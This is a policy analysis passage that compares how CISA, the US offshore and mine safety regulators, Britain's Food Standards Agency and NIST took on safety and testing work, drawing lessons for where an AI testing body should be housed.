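CISA's worst failure involved the systems over which it had the most authority. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and got into nine federal agencies. CISA's detection system, Einstein, missed the hackers because it mainly looked for known threats. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack, and CISA then ordered agencies to disconnect the affected software. Access and legal powers would likewise be little help to an AI testing institution if its tests were designed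 to find the wrong dangers.

### The 2020 dismissal and the cuts

CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, set up a web page to correct false rumours about the 2020 election. On 12 November a group of election officials that included CISA called the election "the most secure in American history". President Trump, who was claiming that widespread fraud had cost him the election, fired Krebs by tweet five days later. Krebs's deputy resigned under pressure, and a career official took over. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation into his time in government.

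Before the 2020 election, CISA staff passed reports of false posts about voting to social media companies, which many Republicans saw as government censorship. A federal appeals court restricted such contacts in 2023. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they had a right to sue, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful. Kristi Noem, Trump's choice for homeland security secretary, told senators in January 2025 that CISA had strayed far from its mission and should be smaller.

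The cuts went well beyond this disputed work. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end, a loss of almost 30%. The White House proposed cutting its budget by $495 million, to about $2.4 billion, and eliminating 1,083 positions. A House committee supported a cut of only about $135 million. In spring 2026 the White House asked for a further cut of about $700 million.

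CISA also stopped funding the group that states use to share information about attacks. GAO had cited that group in 2005 as one of the department's effective partnerships. The Senate did not confirm a new CISA director in 2025, so acting leaders managed the losses.

### Why did the Treasury get the AI clearinghouse?

By the spring of 2026, AI models were finding software flaws much faster than people could repair them. In June, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the clearinghouse is to coordinate scans for flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which to repair first. CISA had been coordinating the disclosure and repair of flaws for years, so it seemed the natural host.

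Nick Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CIO Dive that the choice was "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity was among the Treasury's main strengths. He blamed the cuts for CISA's exclusion. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the change of course but said it could not make up for years spent dismantling the country's cyber defences.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order the day after its release, according to FedScoop (2026). He had to consult the heads of CISA and the NSA, among others, before forming the clearinghouse. There is a reasonable case for his department, which has been the lead agency for protecting banks since at least 2003. Banks are obvious targets and can afford good security teams. A treasury secretary can also reach company bosses by phone more easily than an acting agency director can. But hospitals and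 water companies have fewer staff to make repairs, and the Treasury doesn't know them nearly as well.

The law firm partners Austin and Barsky (2026) describe the AI executive order as giving the Treasury and the NSA central roles in overseeing AI. CISA kept a smaller role, which includes telling other agencies to use AI in their defences. CISA began quickly, according to *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) by the security research firm IANS, but its loss of staff and expertise raised doubts about whether it could deliver. IANS advised companies to assess the risks of frontier models themselves, because CISA might rely on AI tools and produce faster but less thorough evaluations.

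CISA's weakness may therefore have become a reason to give new work to someone else. The same could easily happen to an AI testing centre. Leaders could cut its staff and later cite its lack of capacity as a reason to give the next task to a different agency.

### How much was the host to blame?

CISA's budget rose from about $2 billion in 2020 to about $2.9 billion in 2024, and then the agency lost almost a third of its staff in a year. It was in the same department and under the same 2018 act throughout, so neither can explain such a sharp reversal. Most of it must be due to politics and the leaders politicians chose. Major attacks, including SolarWinds, also helped CISA get money while its budget was growing.

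A different host might not have protected CISA's director or its staff. Trump dismissed the NSA's director in April 2025, and his administration cut staff across much of the government that year. A law limiting dismissals might have helped Krebs, but it would not have stopped Congress or the White House from cutting CISA's budget.

DHS's own influence on its cybersecurity work was clearest in the early years, when its personnel and contracting offices delayed the work and its cyber officials had too little rank. It was visible again in October 2025, when Bloomberg News reported that DHS was reassigning staff, many of them from CISA, to agencies carrying out Trump's deportation campaign, and that those who refused could lose their jobs. The secretary could move cybersecurity specialists to immigration work because both belonged to the same department. AI testers would face a similar risk in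 any department with a more urgent main mission, unless the law reserved their posts and budget for testing.

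## What did separation change in oil drilling, mining and food?

Moving a task to a new host is expensive, as the early years of Homeland Security's cyber division show, so a government needs good reason to expect better work before it makes the move. After failures in offshore drilling, mining and food, governments took safety work away from hosts that were also responsible for production. New legal powers, new money and changes in the industries came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what the moves themselves achieved.

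### Why the United States split its offshore regulator

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of about 1,600 people in the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, inspected their offshore rigs and collected royalties, the government's share of the value of the oil and gas. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because its three missions conflicted. Strict inspections could slow production and so reduce royalties, and the leasing staff wanted companies to drill.

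The agency's founders were trying to solve the opposite problem. Before 1982, one Interior bureau sold the offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. The two bureaus duplicated some work, neglected other work and fought over jurisdiction. The Survey was also a scientific body with little interest in accounting, and a commission estimated that its poor collection cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. Interior therefore put all the offshore work in one new agency. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that most people at the time asked only why the agency had not received onshore leasing as well.

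### Did the combined duties cause the failure?

Carrigan studied MMS in detail alongside his statistical comparison of federal agencies, and found little sign that collecting royalties had weakened its inspections. The staff who collected royalties hardly worked with those who did inspections. In September 2008, Louisiana had 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators but only 0.4% of its accounting and budget staff, most of whom were in Colorado. When companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not send the corrections to the people checking royalties.

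Royalty collection was also the part of the agency that was obviously in trouble. Between 1986 and 2009, GAO, Congress's audit office, wrote 34 reports mainly about royalty collection and seven mainly about offshore management. If the agency had been sacrificing safety for revenue, it should have been better at collecting revenue.

The agency's best-known scandal also fits this account. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that staff in a royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and, in two cases, had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) cites Carrigan's point that the royalty programme was separate from the regulatory offices in location and function.

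A second report, from May 2010, is harder to dismiss. It found that staff at an inspection office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from companies until about 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Reorganising the agency would not have ended those friendships. AI testers who come from AI companies will have similar ties, whichever department employs them.

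Critics also objected that Congress let the agency pay some of its costs out of rent from offshore leases. Carrigan replies that the rent came only from leases not yet producing and that Congress fixed the amount in advance, so approving more wells would not have brought the agency more money.

His budget figures, however, suggest that combining the two jobs did a different kind of harm. Before 1997, each extra dollar for royalty collection coincided with about two dollars less for offshore work. Carrigan takes this as evidence that the two groups competed for money rather than working together to raise revenue. From 1983 to 1997, the offshore safety programme's budget fell 24% after inflation. If Congress was cutting the offshore budget to pay for repairs to royalty collection, then sharing an agency did hurt the safety staff. The figures can't show whether this happened, because the two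 budgets may have moved in opposite directions for unrelated reasons.

Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, since the same division did both and its staff shared studies and offices. Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict, but argues that safety lost out to leasing because of politics. In 1995 Congress cut royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, before companies had the technology to do it safely. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Between 1982 and 1995, agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation, but they testified at only one in the next 14 years.

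The public had also lost interest in the danger. In 1990, people polled by Gallup favored the environment over economic growth by nearly four to one. By early 2010, respondents favored growth by 15 percentage points. The industry's good record probably contributed to this. Offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, less than a third of the total for the decade before. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

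In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) also considers the charge that the agency cooperated too closely with the industry. The White House had encouraged cooperation and, in the 1990s, gave the agency awards for streamlining its work and becoming "customer focused".

Political pressure and conflicting duties could easily have worked together, though. When Congress wanted more leases, its demands went to managers who were also responsible for safety. A separate safety chief could not have stopped the lease sales, but would have had no sales targets to meet and more reason to ask for inspectors. Carrigan concedes that separation might have protected officials somewhat, but he doubts that any agency could have resisted Congress, two presidents and public opinion. The national commission on the spill went further, concluding that combining the duties "led inevitably to internal tensions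 and a confusion of goals".

### What the split changed

Royalty collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and inspection to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. All three agencies stayed in the Interior Department.

At first the split made little difference to daily work. Carrigan cites a 2012 GAO report that found the two bureaus still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. A task force had identified 49 points at which they depended on each other, and a senior official said staff could "walk down the hall" to settle problems. This kept the benefits of coordination but made the separation far less complete than it looked.

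The rules changed much more. Interior halted deepwater drilling for months, then required stronger well designs and more tests of blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. It also made companies adopt safety management plans, which the old agency had been discussing with the industry since the early 1990s. Congress approved $29 million in emergency money, and the administration asked for another $91 million for 2011, including $25 million from inspection fees. Oil companies built equipment to contain large spills. Any of these changes could have made drilling safer without a new bureau.

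Later audits found that the safety bureau was slow to improve:

- GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still relied on policies and procedures for investigating accidents that were older than the disaster.
- GAO added the offshore reorganisation to its list of high-risk government programmes in February 2017, and its audit that year criticised a lack of commitment among the bureau's leaders.
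- GAO took the reorganisation off the list in 2021 because the bureau had dealt with long-standing problems, according to a trade association, Energy Workforce & Technology Council, in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021).
- In January 2024, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that the bureau rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for retiring old wells and platforms. Its citations and orders were "essentially warnings".

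The best evidence for the split comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that a separate bureau automatically gave a safety official a place at regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before the split, offshore safety had come up there mostly after accidents. An AI testing body would gain something similar if its head reported directly to a minister. But Cruickshank added that a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

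### The merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves royalty collection in its own office to avoid conflicts of interest. Carrigan's evidence suggests that keeping royalty collection separate is less important than keeping leasing and safety apart.

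The order argues that two bureaus needed duplicate managers and computer systems, although they already shared locations. It also says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the old agency's structure. That is fair about the explosion's immediate causes, but regulators exist partly to catch such failures, and the national commission did criticise the agency's structure.

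Staff cuts make the merger riskier. The two bureaus had 1,500 employees under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026, and the administration proposed cutting that to 874. The new agency will also have to run more lease sales and oversee the country's first offshore mining industry. The top offshore safety official in Alaska wrote publicly that his office was below sustainable staffing levels, and the administration put him on leave.

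Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that former investigators of offshore regulation warned that the merger could harm safety. Democrats asked GAO to examine whether the merger removed a "firewall" between development and safety, according to E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. In *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department promises that existing requirements will stay in force. In August, however, it proposed loosening a 2016 rule on Arctic drilling and said the change was in line with the merger order. Patteson's *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (2026) reports that the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced his move to Halliburton later that month. Halliburton had done the cement work on the Deepwater Horizon's well.

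The split had little protection because Salazar had created the bureaus by signing an order, and Burgum was able to merge them the same way.

### Mine safety moves to the Labor Department

Congress moved mine safety out of the Interior Department by law, and that separation has lasted. Interior's Bureau of Mines had studied mining accidents since 1910, and its inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941. The bureau also researched ways to help companies produce more minerals. In 1973 Interior moved the inspectors into a separate agency within the department to avoid the appearance of a conflict with the bureau's work on production. In March 1976, two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 transferred the inspectors to the Labor Department, whose main mission is to protect workers,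 and they became part of the new Mine Safety and Health Administration there in 1978.

The death rate in coal mining fell fastest before the transfer from Interior to Labor, according to federal figures. From 1967 to 1969, accidents killed about 180 of every 100,000 coal miners a year, or about 160 without the 78 who died in the Farmington explosion of 1968. The rate was about 64 in 1975–1977, just before the move, and about 40 in 1985–1987. It fell by almost two-thirds in eight years under Interior and by a little over a third in the next ten under Labor. The count of miners includes office workers from 1973, which slightly exaggerates the first fall.

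New powers probably explain much of the early improvement. After Farmington, the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required four full inspections a year of every underground coal mine and made fines compulsory. Interior hired hundreds more inspectors. It had also housed the mine inspectors under the earlier coal safety laws of 1941 and 1952. In *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), the political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford found that the 1941 and 1969 laws reduced deaths but the weaker 1952 law did not.

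Coal mining was also moving to surface mines, where roofs cannot fall on people. These mines produced roughly a third of American coal in the mid-1960s and about 60% by the late 1970s. This shift explains only part of the fall in deaths, because underground mines also became much safer.

The 1977 act may have mattered more for metal and stone mines, where inspectors had much weaker powers before it. It extended compulsory fines and frequent inspections to these mines, and required safety training for miners. Deaths in mines of all kinds fell from 272 in 1977 to 86 in 2000. But inspectors of metal and stone mines got the new powers and the new host at the same time, so these mines' record can't be used to separate the two effects. Employment in metal mining also shrank, which may explain part of the fall.

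The Labor Department's mine inspectors have also had serious failures. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A computer error had kept the mine off a list of candidates for tougher enforcement, and the inspection agency's own review found that inspectors had missed serious hazards. The 1977 act allowed inspectors to repeatedly close parts of a mine that had a pattern of serious violations, but the agency did not put any mine under this regime until 2011.

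### Britain takes food safety from the farm ministry

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food both supported farmers and helped regulate the safety of what they sold. In late 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing animal remains. People could catch a form of it from infected beef, and that form has killed 178 people in Britain.

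Lord Phillips led the official inquiry, which reported in October 2000. It found that the ministry had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, partly because officials worried about cattle exports. The ministry did not ask the government's chief medical officer for advice until March 1988. In 1989 a group of scientists judged that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years, officials and ministers repeated that the risk was remote and treated this provisional opinion as settled.

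This also affected enforcement. In 1989 the government banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease. Many officials thought the ban was just an extra precaution, and slaughterhouses often applied it carelessly. During unannounced visits in 1995, vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

But the inquiry found that the ministry had not had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and feared that the public would panic, so they mounted what the inquiry called a "campaign of reassurance". A health ministry with the same scientific advice could have made some of these mistakes, but it would have had less reason to worry about cattle exports, and doctors would probably have seen the evidence sooner.

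The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. An outbreak of *E. coli* in Scotland in 1996 had added to the pressure for it. The agency is a government department that is not headed by a minister, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. The law makes protecting consumers its main objective and lets it publish the advice it gives to ministers. The agency took over the slaughterhouse inspectors. The government paid for most of the agency's other work from taxes, after dropping a plan to charge each food business £90 a year.

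Food was already becoming safer. BSE cases in cattle had been falling since 1993, and confirmed salmonella infections in England and Wales more than halved between 1997 and 2000, largely because farmers began vaccinating hens.

The new agency's freedom to publish made a clearer difference. In 2014 it tested supermarket chickens for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, and found the bacteria on about 70% of them. It hesitated to name the supermarkets, but named them that November. Within about three years, the share of chickens with the heaviest contamination had fallen from nearly a fifth to less than a tenth. Publicity was probably one reason, along with changes processors made in their factories.

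In 2010 ministers moved the agency's nutrition policy work in England to the health department, and most of its labelling and food composition policy work to the successor of the old farm ministry. In January 2013 Irish regulators announced they had found horsemeat in beef burgers, some of them on sale in Britain. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported that year that the division of duties had caused confusion about who was responsible. Scotland set up its own food agency in 2015, partly in response to the changes in England.

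The agency has since taken on work that brings it closer to the industry again. After Britain left the European Union, it began assessing new foods and additives that companies wanted to sell. In 2024 the government gave it £1.6 million for a programme to help companies developing lab-grown meat understand and meet safety rules. This can teach the agency about a new technology, but it also gives the agency a stake in products reaching the shops.

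| What moved | Powers and money that came with it | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety and royalty collection, into separate Interior offices, 2010–2011 | Stricter drilling rules, $29 million in emergency money and a request for $91 million more | Safety officials got a regular hearing; the bureau was slow to improve investigations and enforcement |
| Mine inspection, from Interior to Labor, 1978 | The existing inspectors, with much stronger powers over metal and stone mines | Coal deaths kept falling, but more slowly than after the 1969 law |
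| Food safety, from the farm ministry to the Food Standards Agency, 2000 | A legal right to publish advice, slaughterhouse inspectors, and funding mostly from taxes and inspection charges | More openness about risks; BSE and salmonella were already in decline |

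## How has NIST handled testing tasks added to its work?

The agencies that took over safety work in drilling, mining and food could inspect companies and punish them. NIST can do neither, but since 2001 Congress and other agencies have asked it to compare commercial products, help set rules for voting machines and investigate collapsed buildings. These tasks are good evidence of what happens when a measurement agency takes on testing.

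### An agency built for measurement

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to give the country reliable units of measurement. Its scientists still keep official time and sell samples of known composition, which laboratories use to check their instruments. They also help write technical standards, most of which are voluntary for companies. A NIST scientist earns respect by measuring something better than anyone has before and publishing the method.

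Under its mission statement, NIST also has a duty to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. It does this mostly by producing measurements that both buyers and sellers trust.

Companies have practical reasons to trust NIST. It cannot fine them or ban a product, so the worst result of a test is usually lost sales. It promises to protect their secrets, and their engineers already work with its staff on standards committees.

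Companies trust NIST, but its own department can still interfere with its work. Around 1950 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, tested AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to revive car batteries, and found it useless. The manufacturer complained, and in 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Hundreds of staff threatened to resign, and Weeks took Astin back. A National Academy of Sciences panel later confirmed the bureau's findings. No law prevented Weeks from dismissing Astin, who kept his job because of the bureau's reputation among scientists.

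### Face recognition

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress told NIST to develop a standard for checking the identities of visa applicants. This made NIST's tests of fingerprint and face recognition software more important. The work suited NIST's culture because it consisted of careful measurement and publication.

Participation is free and open to developers around the world. A developer sends NIST an encrypted, ready-to-run version of its software, which keeps the source code hidden. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and says that NIST will publish all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives the software, so it cannot hide a bad score by withdrawing.

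NIST first runs the software on a few sample images to check that it works as it did for the developer. It then runs the full test on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how NIST keeps these photographs sealed. The software may not contact any outside server, and if it tries, NIST stops all of that developer's tests. Developers may usually enter only once every four months, because with more attempts they could gradually tune their software to the hidden photographs.

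Many customers expect a NIST score or require one in their contracts, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported that seeing a rival do better can also push a developer to improve. Because developers want its test results, NIST gets access without needing legal powers.

In December 2019 NIST published its best-known study of face recognition software, on whether accuracy differs by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Grother and colleagues, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. They measured false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

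False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives.

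These gaps matter because most users apply one threshold to everyone when deciding whether two faces match. A threshold that produces one false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group would produce one in 100 for a group whose false match rate is 100 times higher.

The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents security companies, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on police mugshots had false match rates above 1% for any demographic group. This is compatible with NIST's finding, since one group's rate can be 100 times another's even when both are below 1%. But even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false matches in a million comparisons.

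Customs and Border Protection, which uses face recognition on travellers, responded by defending the technology and the steps it took to make it reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. NIST later published demographic results regularly, so buyers could compare products on these as well. Grother and colleagues also advised users to test their systems on their own photographs, but NIST could not make an agency or police force do so.

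### Voting machines

In 2000, punch-card machines and confusing ballots left Florida's presidential result in dispute. The Help America Vote Act of October 2002 responded by creating the Election Assistance Commission, with four members, and divided the work of checking voting machines between it and NIST:

- NIST's director chairs a committee that drafts guidelines for voting machines, and NIST's staff do the technical research.
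- NIST assesses private laboratories that want to test the machines, and recommends good ones to the commission.
- The commission adopts the guidelines, accredits the laboratories and certifies machines that pass. Each state decides whether to require certification.

The commissioners took office in December 2003, about ten months late. The drafting committee first met in July 2004 and delivered its recommendations in May 2005, and the commission adopted guidelines that December. But the law's new requirements for voting machines took effect in January 2006, so many states had already spent federal money on machines designed before the guidelines existed. The commission did not certify its first machine until 2009.

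In August 2007 the NIST-led committee delivered much stricter guidelines. Their most important idea was "software independence", meaning that an undetected software error must not be able to cause an undetectable change in an election result. In practice, this usually requires a paper record that voters can check. The commission did not adopt the new guidelines. It needed three votes for any decision, and from the end of 2010 it had too few members to act. For three of the next four years it had no members, because some Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish it and the Senate did not confirm replacements.

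A new set of commissioners adopted a modest update in 2015. The federal guidelines did not include software independence until February 2021, more than 13 years after the committee proposed it. The commission certified the first machine under those guidelines in 2025. By the 2020 election, well over 90% of votes already had a paper record, largely because states had acted on their own after years of warnings from computer scientists and fears of Russian hacking.

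NIST caused little of this delay. It finished the 2007 draft before the commission lost its quorum, but had no power to put the draft into effect. An AI tester whose findings need another body's approval could easily have the same problem.

### Collapsed buildings

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began the first investigation of the World Trade Center's collapse in 2001. Its team, mostly volunteer engineers, reached the site almost a month after the attack. The House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2006), the record of an October 2005 hearing, describes complaints that the team had poor access to building records and that workers had disposed of evidence too early. In January 2002 FEMA asked NIST to take over.

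That October, the National Construction Safety Team Act gave NIST powers modelled on those of the NTSB, the transport accident investigator. According to NIST, its teams may enter disaster sites, subpoena evidence, and move and preserve what they find. They cannot assign fault or force anyone to adopt a building code.

FEMA paid $16 million for NIST's World Trade Center inquiry. About 200 people worked on it. They interviewed more than 1,000 people, examined 236 pieces of steel and simulated the collapses on computers. They concluded that the twin towers would probably have survived the crashes and fires if the impact had not knocked fireproofing off the steel. NIST's investigation was clearly more thorough than FEMA's, but the change of host explains only part of the improvement, because NIST also had far more time and money than FEMA's volunteers.

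In 2005 the team made 30 recommendations for safer tall buildings. These had to go through the private organisations that write model codes, and then through the states and cities that decide whether to adopt those codes. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said NIST did not seem to have written them in a form that code writers could easily use. The recommendations affected about 37 national standards, according to NIST's *WTC Disaster Study Recommendations*.

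Code writers nevertheless accepted some of NIST's recommendations fairly quickly. The International Code Council, on whose model code 45 states based their own, included a first set of changes in its 2007 supplement. NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report* for 2008 says that the council's members approved 23 more major changes that year. The changes included stronger bonding of fireproofing and an extra stairway in very tall new buildings. This is a good record for an agency that could only persuade, although the scale of the disaster must have helped.

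Later investigations have been slow. On 24 June 2021, part of Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. NIST (2026) announced the cause almost exactly five years later. Two connections between garage columns and the pool deck had failed about three weeks before the collapse, and the extra load gradually overwhelmed the connections around them. The original design fell well short of the building codes of its time.

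NIST had not yet published the recommendations from its Surfside investigation when it announced this. *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Foreman, Estrich and Lane, 2026) reports that Florida introduced compulsory inspections of ageing condominiums in 2022, and that the organisations that write structural codes were also responding before the final report.

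There were good reasons for some of the delay. The pandemic interfered with evidence collection, and the team tested two dozen possible explanations and built replicas of parts of the building. In its *NIST NCSTAC 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee praises the work and expects the final report to be "authoritative", but it also describes public frustration with how long the investigation had taken. In a separate inquiry into Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the team finished collecting data only in 2024, partly because of contract problems.

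The same committee reports that NIST did not open a formal investigation of the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires because it lacked money and staff. The House committee's staff had seen this risk 20 years earlier. They noted that NIST had no dedicated fund for investigations and had not yet used its new powers independently after later building failures, including those caused by Hurricane Katrina. Some outsiders doubted that a research institution had the right culture for the job. The cultural explanation fits Wilson's theory, but the lack of money would have discouraged any agency.

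### The random number generator

NIST also writes cryptographic standards. Federal agencies must use them to protect unclassified information, and companies around the world often adopt them. Its most serious failure in this work involved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random-looking numbers. Encryption systems use such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

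The generator starts with a secret number, s₀, and two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and x( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate. In each round the generator does two calculations:

s₁ = x(s₀P), which becomes the new secret number

r₁ = x(s₁Q), which it releases as output after removing 16 bits

The next secret number will be x(s₁P). An outsider should not be able to calculate it, because the output reveals only s₁Q. But anyone who knows a number e such that P = eQ can multiply s₁Q by e to get s₁P, and from that the next secret number and all later output. The 16 missing bits leave at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can check quickly. Working out e from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the two points could have picked e first, giving themselves a hidden way in, called a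 trapdoor.

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, contributed the generator to a private standards committee and supplied P and Q. NIST belonged to the committee and based its own standard on the committee's work. In 2005 the committee learned that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006 researchers found that the generator's output was not quite random. Removing more bits from each output would have fixed that problem and made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary. NIST accepted this and published the standard that year.

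The standard let users generate their own points but recommended the NSA's, and products had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated products implemented the generator, and some versions of a widely used security library made it the default. After researchers publicised the weakness in 2007, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator.

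In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, but it did not remove it from its draft guidance until April 2014, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported. NIST published the final revision in June 2015.

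NIST asked its main advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had gone wrong, and the board recruited seven outside experts. Its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes an assessment by one of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, who thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Felten found that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. NIST's staff were short of time, and none of them was an expert on this kind of curve. NIST was also reluctant to change the generator because the Defense Department was already using it.

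NIST could not stop working with the NSA, because the law required it to consult the agency. The NSA had also improved some earlier standards. The advisory board therefore recommended that NIST hire more experts so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In its reply, NIST (2015) said it had directed another $6 million to cryptography and related work, would normally publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, and was revising its agreement with the agency.

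NIST had already used a better model in 1997, when it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new encryption standard and attack one another's designs. A Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is still used worldwide. The open competition gave NIST the help of experts it did not have to employ, and no single partner could control the result. Secret AI tests cannot offer the same protection, and under Trump's 2026 order NIST is again advising on work led by the NSA.

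### The 2026 AI programme and the tests that suit NIST

In July 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the face recognition tests, started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations provide unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) plans to publish named models' scores on a leaderboard. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. In these tests, according to NIST, models analyse images related to quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST aims eventually to have hundreds of tasks.

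AITE measures how well models do useful work. CAISI, the AI testing centre elsewhere in NIST, looks for dangers and shares many of its findings only with developers and officials. A low AITE score may embarrass a developer but is unlikely to delay a launch.

Keeping the data secret will be harder for AITE than it was for face recognition tests, because leading AI companies rarely let their most valuable models leave their own servers. If NIST sends its questions to those servers, it will need guarantees that the companies won't log them, like the guarantees AISI wants from developers.

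NIST is best suited to repeated, public comparisons for which it can hold the data, knows the subject well and has something that developers want. Tests of accuracy and reliability for buyers of AI fit this description better than urgent tests for hidden dangers, where developers know more about their models than NIST does, the NSA knows more about some of the threats, and a launch may be only weeks away. NIST could still host the urgent tests, since for years it has persuaded companies to hand over secret software. But the testers would need a protected budget, reporting deadlines, and enough experts of their own to disagree with the NSA.

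## How has AI testing fared in the US Commerce Department?

Congress passed laws assigning NIST its work on voting machines and collapsed buildings. NIST got AI testing through an executive order, which made it much easier for later officials to rename the testing body, change its purpose and take over its supervision.

### Why the work went to NIST

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI, including its potential to cause harm. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do this work. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November, as Britain's AI safety summit opened.

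NIST was an easy choice, though the administration doesn't seem to have published a comparison of possible hosts. At Congress's request, NIST had already written a guide to managing AI risks, which it published that January after consulting companies at length. Biden's order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to Commerce, so the department needed people who could understand the results. The commerce secretary could also set up an office without a new law.

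In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend. The staff feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. He was appointed in April. The dispute resembles the clash of cultures that Wilson described, but it doesn't seem to have done lasting harm.

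### The first agreements and tests

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company.

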